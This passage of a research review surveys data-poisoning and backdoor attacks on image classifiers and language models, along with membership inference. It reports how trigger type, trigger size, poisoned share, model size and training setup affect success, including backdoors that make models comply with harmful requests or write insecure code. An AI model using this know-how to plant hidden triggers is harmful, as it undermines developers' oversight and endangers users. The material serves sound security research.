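Training with a stronger pattern sometimes made the attack less successful. With 1,154 poisoned images and a test strength of 0.1, the attack succeeded 45% of the time after training at a strength of 0.1, but only 14% after training at 0.2. Flynn and colleagues likewise found that strong training triggers can weaken an attack that uses a weaker trigger at test time.

Two well-known backdoor attacks, SSBA and WaNet, use triggers that differ from image to image. SSBA uses a neural network to hide an attacker's text string in the image as a faint disturbance, while WaNet bends the image slightly. According to Abad and colleagues, WaNet's training bends 10% of the images and gives them the attacker's label. It bends another 20% with added noise and keeps their correct labels, so that the network learns to respond to the attacker's particular distortion rather than to bending in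 general. *BackdoorBench* found that attacks with varying triggers generally succeeded less often on VGG-19, an older 19-layer design, than on two newer designs, although a simple patch worked especially well on VGG-19. With these attacks, small changes in the weights could also greatly change the loss on poisoned examples, while the loss was more stable for most fixed triggers.

**Correct labels.** Someone who checks the labels of a training set could find most of the poisoned examples described so far. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that really belong to the target class. The network can already classify these images by their content, so it gains little from learning the trigger. Attackers therefore often alter the images as well, to make their normal features harder to use. Khaddaj and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 with a small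 ResNet:

| Labels of poisoned images | Other changes to the images | Poisoned share | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (two versions) | None | 1.5% | 20% and 50% |
| Wrong (two versions) | None | 5% | 13% and 11% |
| Correct | Altered | 1.5% | 76% |
| Correct | Altered | 5% | 42% |
| Correct | None | 5% | 72% |
| Correct | None | 10% | 52% |

Clean accuracy was 86% to 87% in every case. The last column shows how often the network still gave the true label, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack. This measures attack success only roughly, because it counts every kind of error and a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. Even so, correct labels clearly made the attack harder. At a share of 5%, altering the images lowered accuracy on triggered images from 72% to 42%. This supports the account of learning above, since the network relied more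 on the trigger when the trigger did more to lower the loss.

**Changes to the weights.** An attacker who controls the finished model can strengthen a backdoor without further training. Gu and colleagues found the neurons in their US traffic-sign network that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them. With a factor of 20, the Swedish network built from it was 68.3% accurate on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. With a factor of 100, it was 59.4% accurate on clean signs and 30.8% on triggered ones. The multiplication needs no data, but the researchers had used data to plant the backdoor and find the neurons.

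**Triggers in text.** The simplest text trigger is a rare word. Wei, Fan and colleagues give the example of putting "cf" in front of a question. A fixed sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie," can also be a trigger. Both look out of place. A style trigger rewrites the whole text while keeping its meaning, for example in the manner of the Bible or a legal document, or as a series of steps, so no single word reveals it. On classification tasks, the researchers found style triggers about as effective as word and sentence triggers, or better. Most of their tests used models that generate text. In those tests, the biblical style produced the attacker's content at least 97% of the time, even on tasks the attacker had not known about when planting the backdoor. The same content appeared in response to at most 2.5% of clean inputs.

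### Network size, poisoned share and trigger strength

If backdoors depend on spare capacity, larger classifiers should be easier to backdoor. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) compared two networks of the same family, ResNet-18 (about 12 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (about 26 million). They fine-tuned pretrained versions of both on ten ImageNet classes, using a faint pattern over the whole image as the trigger.

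| Poisoned share | Passes over the data | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-50: attack success | Clean accuracy (ResNet-18, ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 42% | 72% | 95.9%, 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 53% | 81% | 97.4%, 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88% | 94% | 95.7%, 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 89% | 95% | 97.2%, 98.9% |

The larger network was easier to backdoor in every row, but the difference shrank from about 30 percentage points to 6 when the poisoned share of the training data tripled. The attacker wanted the network to label each class as the next one. That rule is more complex than assigning everything to a single class, so the experiment may overstate how much size matters for a simpler attack.

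Simple models cannot learn some backdoor rules. In a linear classifier with two classes, a trigger adds a fixed amount to the score. This pushes every input toward the same class, so a single trigger cannot swap the two classes. Cinà and colleagues therefore had to give their linear classifiers a separate trigger for each class.

They also varied the capacity of simple classifiers through regularization. To measure how readily each classifier learned a backdoor, they multiplied the poisoned part of the loss by a weight β, which they raised from 0 to 1. Flexible classifiers learned the backdoor at a low β, while strongly regularized ones learned it slowly as β rose. With some settings, clean accuracy was high and the backdoor mostly failed, but fewer settings had this result when the trigger was larger or more visible. This agrees with the theory, since a classifier with just enough capacity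 for its normal task has little capacity left to learn the backdoor.

Two studies outside ordinary classifier training also found that small models are harder to backdoor. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested models that learn to match images with captions. It scored each backdoor by how much more similar the model's embeddings of two images were when both carried the trigger, in standard deviations. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. One with 5 million sometimes did, with scores from 0.3 to 5.4, and one with 30 million always did, with scores from 5.1 to 5.9. The size of the training set made almost no difference.

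*Attack of the Tails* (2020) studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In one task, it varied the model's width from 25 to 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at widths of 100 and above and became harder below that. The smaller models were also worse at their normal task, which is a drawback of using a small model as a defense.

Comparisons between different designs are less clear. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models, using four pretrained networks, poisoned shares from 0.5% to 2%, and square triggers of different sizes, positions and colors. VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. The researchers attribute VGG-19's result to its large capacity, but capacity does not explain AlexNet's. They retrained all three of AlexNet's large fully connected layers but little more than the output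 layer in GoogLeNet, so AlexNet had far more adjustable weights than GoogLeNet and was still harder to backdoor. They suspect the reason is dropout, a regularization method that randomly switches off units during training and is applied at a different point in AlexNet than in VGG-19, but they did not establish the cause.

The attack's success may depend on whether the layers that the user leaves unchanged already respond to the trigger. When Abad and colleagues retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the attack almost never worked. Chen and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of a face recognition network, but their attack succeeded 99.9% of the time with just 11 images blended with random noise. With a faint cartoon picture instead of noise, they needed 1,154 images to reach 93%. The number of adjustable weights was the same with both patterns, so the difference came from the trigger.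 Part of it may be because the noise pattern was also stronger.

Trigger size often made more difference than the choice of network. In one of Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, widening the square trigger from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate on a ResNet from 40% to over 90%. They concluded that trigger size mattered more than the poisoned share, at least within the narrow range of shares they tested. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) also found a strong correlation between patch size and success. Position mattered too, but its effect varied by dataset. On a 200-class dataset, triggers in the middle of the image worked far better than those in the corners, while on MNIST and CIFAR-10, small triggers worked worse in the middle.

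Larger classifiers are therefore usually easier to backdoor when the design and the attack stay the same, but the difference can almost disappear once the attacker uses enough poison or a strong enough trigger. Most of these experiments also don't show whether capacity itself causes the difference, because the larger networks tended to be more accurate and may have learned features of every kind more easily.

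### A memorized exception or a learned feature?

Some researchers think a network that acquires a backdoor memorizes an exception to its normal rule, much as it memorizes a mislabeled image. Others, including Khaddaj and colleagues, argue that it learns an ordinary feature that nothing in the data marks as malicious.

Feldman's definition of memorization makes the first view testable. If a network memorizes each poisoned example separately, leaving one out of training should restore the true label for that example. If the network learns a shared feature, the other poisoned examples should be enough to give the omitted one the attacker's label. Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave them all the same label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. They then measured how strongly the networks gave a triggered image the attacker's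 label when that image had not been in their half:

*g*(*k*) = average output on omitted triggered images when the training set contains *k* triggered images

The strength of the feature is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*). The output rose steadily with *k*, while the output on clean images did not change. The networks had therefore learned something that applied to images they had never seen. Every attack with a high success rate on test images implies the same.

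This shows that the network does not only memorize individual images, but the exception could also be a rule about a group of inputs, as in Manoj and Blum's theory. Such a rule can apply to new images and still need spare capacity. The five noisy copies in Chen and colleagues' experiment are an extreme case because that group contains little more than one photograph.

In clean-label attacks, every poisoned image has the right label, so the training data contain no exception to the normal rule, yet the networks still learned to rely on the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues describe one such attack, in which the trigger is a hat on a cat. They also point out that deer antlers, like tennis balls, can act as a trigger in networks trained on unmodified images. If a malicious trigger and a natural one can have the same effect, a defender needs some further assumption to tell them apart.

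Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. This held in seven of their eight experiments, where an estimate of feature strength separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, with 5% of the images poisoned, the AUC was only 0.61. The networks in that experiment trained on half of the dataset, which included about 1,250 poisoned images. Adding more no longer changed the networks' output, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the backdoor worked. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. The measured strength of a feature therefore depends on how many examples of it the network has already seen.

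The claim that nothing marks the trigger as malicious is also weaker when the attack uses wrong labels. If a picture of a ship with a white square on it is labeled "dog", a learning algorithm may treat the square like any other feature, but a person who checks the label can see that it is wrong.

Cinà and colleagues found that ResNet-18 came closest to ResNet-50 when the poisoned share was largest. A shared feature explains this better than separate storage of each poisoned example, because additional examples reinforce the same rule. With separate storage, more poison would use up more capacity, and small networks should have particular trouble with large poisoned shares. Even to learn a shared feature, the network needs enough adjustable weights, or suitable existing features, to detect the trigger and override its normal answer. The 1-million-parameter model that never acquired a backdoor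 may have lacked them. Seddik and Seddik's quadratic model combines the two ideas. Its extra unit has a weight of zero when the model trains on clean data, and they prove that poisoning gives the unit a nonzero weight, so that this spare capacity becomes a trigger detector.

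## Membership inference on language models trained for the purpose

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on a text is the average negative log probability it assigned to each correct next token. A membership attacker can use this loss as they would a classifier's. Large language models have far more parameters than most image classifiers, but they also train on far more data, so it is not obvious which leaks more.

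Membership inference is hard to test fairly on released models because their developers seldom publish the training data. Some researchers have used texts newer than the model as non-members, but an attack can identify these by date alone. Researchers who train their own models can split one collection at random into members and non-members. Any difference in the model's behavior on the two groups must then come from training. Because training is expensive, the models in these experiments have been much smaller than commercial ones.

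### Measuring storage with random strings

The random-label experiment showed that networks can store arbitrary data, but not how much. A random label from ten classes takes only about 3.3 bits, so a network can fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels by storing some 166,000 bits. Morris and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much a model can store in total in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models with the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no general pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

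The measurement relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a string the probability *p*, a suitable code can write the string down in −log₂ *p* bits. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so without the model it takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The model has stored whatever it saves:

stored bits = sum over all strings of (704 + log₂ *p*)

For example, if the trained model gives a string a probability of 2^(−104), it has stored 600 of the 704 bits.

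As the researchers added strings, the total rose at first and then leveled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits for each one. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate. By this measure, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 of the strings in full. If it trains on 50,000 strings, it still holds 3.6 million bits, an average of 72 per string.

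Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so training leaves most of the extra bits unused. The estimate is for ordinary training, and a different procedure might store more information in the same weights.

Real text is harder to measure because a model can predict much of it from general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues therefore count only the bits that a model saves beyond what a good general model of text would save. This is a practical counterpart of the quantity in Brown and colleagues' proofs, which also excludes whatever follows from the general pattern. The amount stored about particular examples rose with dataset size until it reached the model's capacity, then fell as the model relied more on general patterns. The figure of 3.6 bits is therefore a ceiling, and a model trained on a lot of text may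 store less than that about its examples.

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text:

- storage capacity = 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes
- text / capacity = 7 terabytes / 3.6 gigabytes ≈ 1,900

This capacity averages only about 2 bits per 1,000 tokens, but a model need not spread it evenly, and 3.6 gigabytes can hold many complete documents. The texts that Morris and colleagues' models memorized most tended to contain rare words, often from languages other than English.

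### How leakage falls as the data outgrow the model

Morris and colleagues then trained models on different amounts of real text and attacked them with a loss threshold. They report the F1 score, which combines the attack's precision with its true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

With equal numbers of members and non-members, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

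The results followed an S-shaped curve. The score is close to 1 when the dataset is small relative to the model, drops steeply as the data outgrow the capacity, and then flattens out just above 0.5. The researchers fitted the curve to small models and used it to choose dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 on two larger ones:

| Parameters | Training examples | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
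|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 125 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 125 million | 13.6 million | 7 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 billion | 170.7 million | 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The predictions were good at both ends and too high in the middle, where the curve is steepest and a small error in its position changes the predictions most.

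According to this curve, a large model is no more exposed than a small one if its training data is proportionally larger. Developers often scale the two together. "Compute-optimal" training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio from the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling study, and at that ratio the curve is almost at 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example above trains on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, so a loss threshold should do no better than random guessing on an average text from its training data.

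### The likelihood-ratio attack on language models

A loss threshold is a weak attack, so its failure might reflect the attack more than the model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested the much stronger LiRA, which uses reference models to learn what loss to expect on each example with and without training on it. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of data from C4, a public collection of web pages. Each attack in the main experiments used 128 reference models, and doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

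When the models made one pass over a compute-optimal amount of text, the results were:

| Parameters | Training tokens | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 0.553 |

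LiRA did better than random guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Leakage did not rise steadily with size, since the billion-parameter model was less vulnerable to the attack than the 10-million-parameter model.

The differences in AUC between the models in the table probably mean little. Hayes and colleagues had expected AUC to stay about the same, because data and model size grew together. In another of their experiments, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.573 after one pass over about the same amount of text, 0.11 lower than the model of that size in the table. They attributed the difference to a different learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and to chance variation between runs. It is nearly as large as the difference between the most and least exposed models in the table.

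The researchers also trained models of different sizes on the same number of examples, about 8.3 million, and repeated each attack 16 times. This time, the true positive rate rose with every increase in model size at each false positive rate they checked, although it varied more between runs in the larger models. This is the clearest evidence from language models for the capacity account. It also agrees with the curve of Morris and colleagues, because with a fixed dataset, tokens per parameter fell from more than 300 in the smallest model to about three in the largest.

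Shrinking the dataset has a less regular effect when the model sees each example only once. For 140-million-parameter models trained on 50,000 to 10 million examples, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million examples and fell below 0.7 at both extremes. A model that makes one pass over 50,000 examples updates its weights only a few times, so it probably has plenty of free capacity but little chance to store anything in it.

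### Repeated passes

The number of passes over the data turned out to matter a great deal. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a full compute-optimal dataset and again with two passes over half of it, so that both models processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the single pass and 0.744 for the two passes. Longer runs with 140 million parameters gave these AUCs:

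| Passes completed | About 7 million examples | About 500,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| 2 | – | 0.864 |
| 3 | – | 0.944 |
| 10 | 0.797 | – |
| 13 | – | Close to 1 |

After one pass, the model trained on a fourteenth of the data was only slightly easier to attack. Two more passes took the attack from poor to very good, although the model's capacity had not changed. Capacity limits how much a model can store about its examples, but how much it does store depends on how often it is trained on them. The curve of Morris and colleagues does not account for the number of passes, so it should not be read as a prediction for every training schedule.

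A text can also be repeated because the dataset contains duplicates of it. Hayes and colleagues removed duplicates from C4, which reduced it from about 365 million texts to 350 million, and the AUC hardly changed (0.683 before, 0.680 after). This is weak evidence against an effect of duplicates. The filter removed only 4% of the texts, and each model trained on about 7 million, so most pairs of duplicates would not have been in the same training set. The AUC is also computed over all examples, so it would hide a large effect on the few texts with many copies.

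### Why the two studies are compatible

At 20 tokens per parameter, the curve of Morris and colleagues predicts a score of practically 0.5, which is chance level, while LiRA achieved AUCs of up to 0.699, clearly above chance. The two scores are different metrics.

The main reason is that LiRA adjusts for the difficulty of each text, while a loss threshold does not. Across a large collection, differences in difficulty affect the loss much more than having seen a text once does, so a single threshold cannot detect the small drop in loss from training on it. LiRA needs many reference models to make this adjustment. Its AUC was 0.594 with four reference models that had trained on the example and 0.678 with 64. RMIA, which needs fewer reference models, did better with four (0.643) but improved only to 0.658 with 64.

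The average also hides differences between examples. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues estimated how often LiRA would correctly recognize each of 16.8 million texts as a member. The mean rate was 54%, barely better than guessing, but the rate was above 60% for a substantial number of texts. Texts that the model saw near the end of training were more exposed, presumably because later training had not overwritten what it had stored about them. Long texts and texts with many rare words were also more exposed. This fits Feldman's account of the long tail, although the effect of timing is unrelated to how unusual a text is.

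Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting, but that may be too strong. LiRA's AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.576 when they gave it the model's raw output scores, averaged over the text, instead of the model's loss. If the choice of score matters this much, a better one might raise the AUC above what they found.

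### Unstable verdicts

Because training involves chance, two models trained on the same data can differ in which members they expose. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 examples, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data. They then attacked every copy with the same reference models. Overall success was stable, with an AUC of 0.752 ± 0.007. To see whether the verdicts on individual texts were equally stable, they computed a flip rate, the chance that two of the copies lead to opposite verdicts on a text. If a share θ of all possible copies leads to the verdict "member",

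flip rate = 2θ(1 − θ)

This is 0 when all the copies agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The researchers called a verdict a coin flip if a statistical test could not distinguish the split from an even one. For 127 copies, that means a split of 75 to 52 or closer.

At a false positive rate of 2%, about 18% of members had coin-flip verdicts. The share rose to 40% when splits of up to about 92 to 35 were included. Among non-members, the two figures were 0.03% and 0.2%. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the members that the attack correctly identified had coin-flip verdicts.

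Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict of this kind is not reliable evidence about the text in question. The term "coin flip" is somewhat misleading, though. If an attack flags one member in half of the copies but flags only one non-member in 1,000, a flag is still far more likely for that member than for a typical non-member. The instability mainly means that the attack would miss that member half the time, so an auditor who finds no leak in one model cannot assume that retraining on the same data would be equally safe.

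### Membership without extraction

Hayes and colleagues tested whether a successful membership attack is a sign that the model could reproduce the text, as people often assume. They used a 140-million-parameter model after one compute-optimal training pass and took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

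For most of the texts, this probability was below about 10^(−44). The highest was 0.0067, or about one correct completion in 150 attempts. With the possible exception of that text, even those the attack most confidently identified as members were practically impossible to extract. The researchers found no correlation between a text's exposure to membership inference and its exposure to extraction.

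Membership inference needs far less stored information than extraction does. Suppose training on a text raises the probability of a 50-token passage from 10^(−47) to 10^(−44). The passage is now 1,000 times as likely, which corresponds to about 10 stored bits, and an attacker with good reference models might well notice the change. Generating the passage would still take around 10^44 attempts, because extraction requires the model to have stored, or be able to predict, nearly all of the text.

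Morris and colleagues also found membership inference easier than extraction. In some of their experiments, the membership attack scored 0.97 even though they could extract no training text, so a low extraction rate does not rule out a membership leak. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, their models completed texts from the training set no more often than texts from the test set. A correct completion in that case suggests good prediction and does not prove that the model memorized anything.

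### Fine-tuned models

Many organizations fine-tune, or further train, a model pretrained on general text, using a smaller dataset of their own. This dataset may contain medical notes or customer emails, so membership can matter more than it does for public web pages. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuned models as significantly more vulnerable than pretrained ones, because the datasets are much smaller and the model often passes over them several times. The same conditions brought the AUC close to 1 in the experiments of Hayes and colleagues. The attacker can often download the original model as well, and use its loss on a text to estimate roughly how difficult the text is without training reference models.

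The attacks do not always work well. In one set of results from *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, most of them near 0.6. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacks caught between 0.8% and 5.3% of members. The best of these AUCs is only a little higher than LiRA's best on compute-optimal models, although LiRA needed 128 reference models to reach its best.

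An organization can also fine-tune a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller number of added ones. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* cites work suggesting that this may reduce memorization, as the capacity account would predict.

A rough calculation suggests that the smaller capacity alone may not be enough. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 emails of 500 tokens each. That is 5 million tokens, or less than 0.001 per parameter, so the model has far more capacity than it needs to store them all. With LoRA, the company might train about 4 million added weights, which raises the ratio to about 1.2 tokens per trainable weight. At that ratio, the curve of Morris and colleagues would still predict an F1 score of about 0.9 for a model trained from scratch.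 They did not fit the curve to fine-tuned models, whose added weights can build on what the original model learned, so the true score could be quite different.

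## Backdoor experiments on language models of different sizes

A backdoored language model can respond to its trigger with any kind of text, such as nonsense, a reply in another language, or help with a request it would otherwise refuse, whereas a backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label. Generated text has no single correct answer, so researchers have to measure the attack's success differently for each behavior.

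If the behavior is easy to recognize, they can still use the attack success rate. For nonsense, they can use perplexity. If the *T* tokens of a text had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*)

If a model assigns each token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text has a perplexity of 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens.

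Some backdoors have no visible effect until later in training. For example, a model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so researchers can't tell whether a trigger makes it comply with them. Anthropic gives this as one reason for choosing a backdoor that makes the model output nonsense in the largest experiment so far, which it ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

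### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its dataset grew. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a 0.1% share would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

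The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on compute-optimal amounts of text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and repeated the training with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

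To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents and compute-optimal data, the results were:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen before perplexity rose sharply | Rise in perplexity late in training |
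|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 150–250 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 100–200 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 100–125 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 100–125 | 400–500 |

The last two columns are approximate values from Anthropic's published charts. Models of all four sizes acquired the backdoor, although the poisoned share was 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. With 500 documents, the four curves largely overlapped and ended between about 355 and 460. With 100 documents, no model acquired the backdoor. In the two largest models, perplexity began to rise soon after the hundredth document, so 100 may have been only slightly too few.

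The runs with half and twice the usual data separate the effect of the amount of clean data from that of model size. At each of the two smaller model sizes, perplexity rose after about the same number of poisoned documents, even though the amount of clean text varied by a factor of four.

The number of documents needed is only "near-constant", however. With 250 documents, the smallest model acquired the backdoor last and showed the weakest effect, so the largest models needed somewhat fewer examples. The experiment tested only one very simple behavior, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than today's largest models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models or applies to more complex behaviors.

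### Other behaviors and other stages of training

Souly and colleagues tested a second behavior, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. This requires the model to continue fluently in a different language, whereas it could produce nonsense just by losing its ability to predict text. To save computation, the researchers resumed training the open model Pythia-6.9B from a published version saved about halfway through its training.

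When the share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, attack success rates were similar for models that had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples. The triggers were also fairly specific, since the models mostly continued in English after a phrase that was only similar to the trigger.

How the poisoned examples were grouped into batches made some difference. A model updates its weights after each batch, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned examples in one batch wastes some of them. In the main experiment, the few hundred poisoned documents probably almost all fell in different batches, so there would have been nearly as many updates on poisoned data as poisoned documents.

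In another test, the researchers trained three Pythia checkpoints, each from a different point in training, on batches containing only poisoned examples. The latest checkpoint had seen four times as much clean data as the earliest, but all three reached a high success rate after four batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore be nearly independent of the amount of clean data and still depend heavily on the behavior and the training procedure.

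Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarized the results with a fitted formula, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

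attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn against using the formula to make predictions for much larger datasets, because other formulas could fit the same results.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

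### Why model size made so little difference

One explanation is that two effects cancel out. A larger model trains on more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The other is that a simple trigger needs only a few hundred poisoned examples at any model size and that clean data barely interfere with it, which backdoor theory allows when clean text never contains the trigger.

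The main comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the larger models were also trained on more clean data. The runs with half and twice the data favor the second explanation, because they show no clear dilution that greater learning efficiency would need to offset. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data in two small models, while the amount of data in the main comparison varied by a factor of more than 20.

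Ordinary facts also take tens to hundreds of repetitions to learn. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on questions about these facts rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose between about 10 and 100 exposures. By these standards, 250 documents is a normal number of exposures for learning a single association.

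A lack of storage capacity is unlikely to have limited any of the models in the 250-document experiment. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, the smallest could hold about 2.2 billion bits. Suppose that it memorized all the nonsense in the 250 documents word for word, at about 650 tokens per document and 17.6 bits per token (for a vocabulary of about 200,000):

250 × 650 × 17.6 ≈ 2.9 million bits

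This is about 0.13% of the model's capacity, and the rule "after the trigger, produce random tokens" takes far less. But learning the clean text also uses capacity, so the calculation does not prove that the model would use any for the backdoor.

Because of that competition, whether a model learns something can depend on its share of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. With the usual amount of training, its accuracy began to improve steadily only when the share exceeded about 30%. Larger models could learn the biographies from a smaller share.

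Gu, Lyu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, because it uses the model's limited capacity wherever that lowers the average loss most. Five separate facts about each of 320,000 people take up a lot of capacity, and when they make up a small share of the training data, storing them lowers the loss too little to be worthwhile. A backdoor is a single rule that lowers the loss on every poisoned document, so it lowers the loss much more for the capacity it uses. It is therefore plausible that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for a small rule, but this might not hold for a backdoor that requires the model to store a lot of information.

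To separate the effects of capacity and learning efficiency, researchers would need to train models of different sizes on the same clean and poisoned data, and record how quickly each one learns the backdoor and the backdoor's final success rate. If small models only learn less efficiently, they should reach the same success rate as large ones after more poisoned examples, whereas if they lack capacity, their success rate should level off at a lower value however many they see. A second test would keep the model's size fixed and train it to memorize other material as well, such as random strings, which should weaken the backdoor if capacity is the limit.

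In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. The datasets were the same size for every model, so extra clean data for larger models could not hide an effect of model size. Larger models learned the harmful behavior faster on average, although the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

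This supports the idea that larger models learn more from each example, but only one of the three datasets contained a backdoor. That dataset trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence that larger models learned this faster suggestive but inconclusive. The models had also been pretrained, so the larger ones may have learned faster because they already had better features.

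### Later tests of the constant count

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found that once fine-tuning data included about 50 poisoned examples, their trigger made the model begin its answer with a particular word almost every time. The size of the model or the dataset had little effect. They tested Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with between 5 and 250 poisoned.

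The attack's other aim was to get unsafe answers, and its success rate at this leveled off at 60% to 80% in the Llama models. GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to give the chosen word after about 50 examples, but it ended its response there, so its rate of unsafe answers was close to zero. Two models can therefore need a similar number of examples to learn a trigger even when the trigger's practical effect is very different.

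More complex behavior can require many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model never learned a backdoor involving the use of software tools from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data, but commonly learned it from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant for a given behavior but varies between behaviors.

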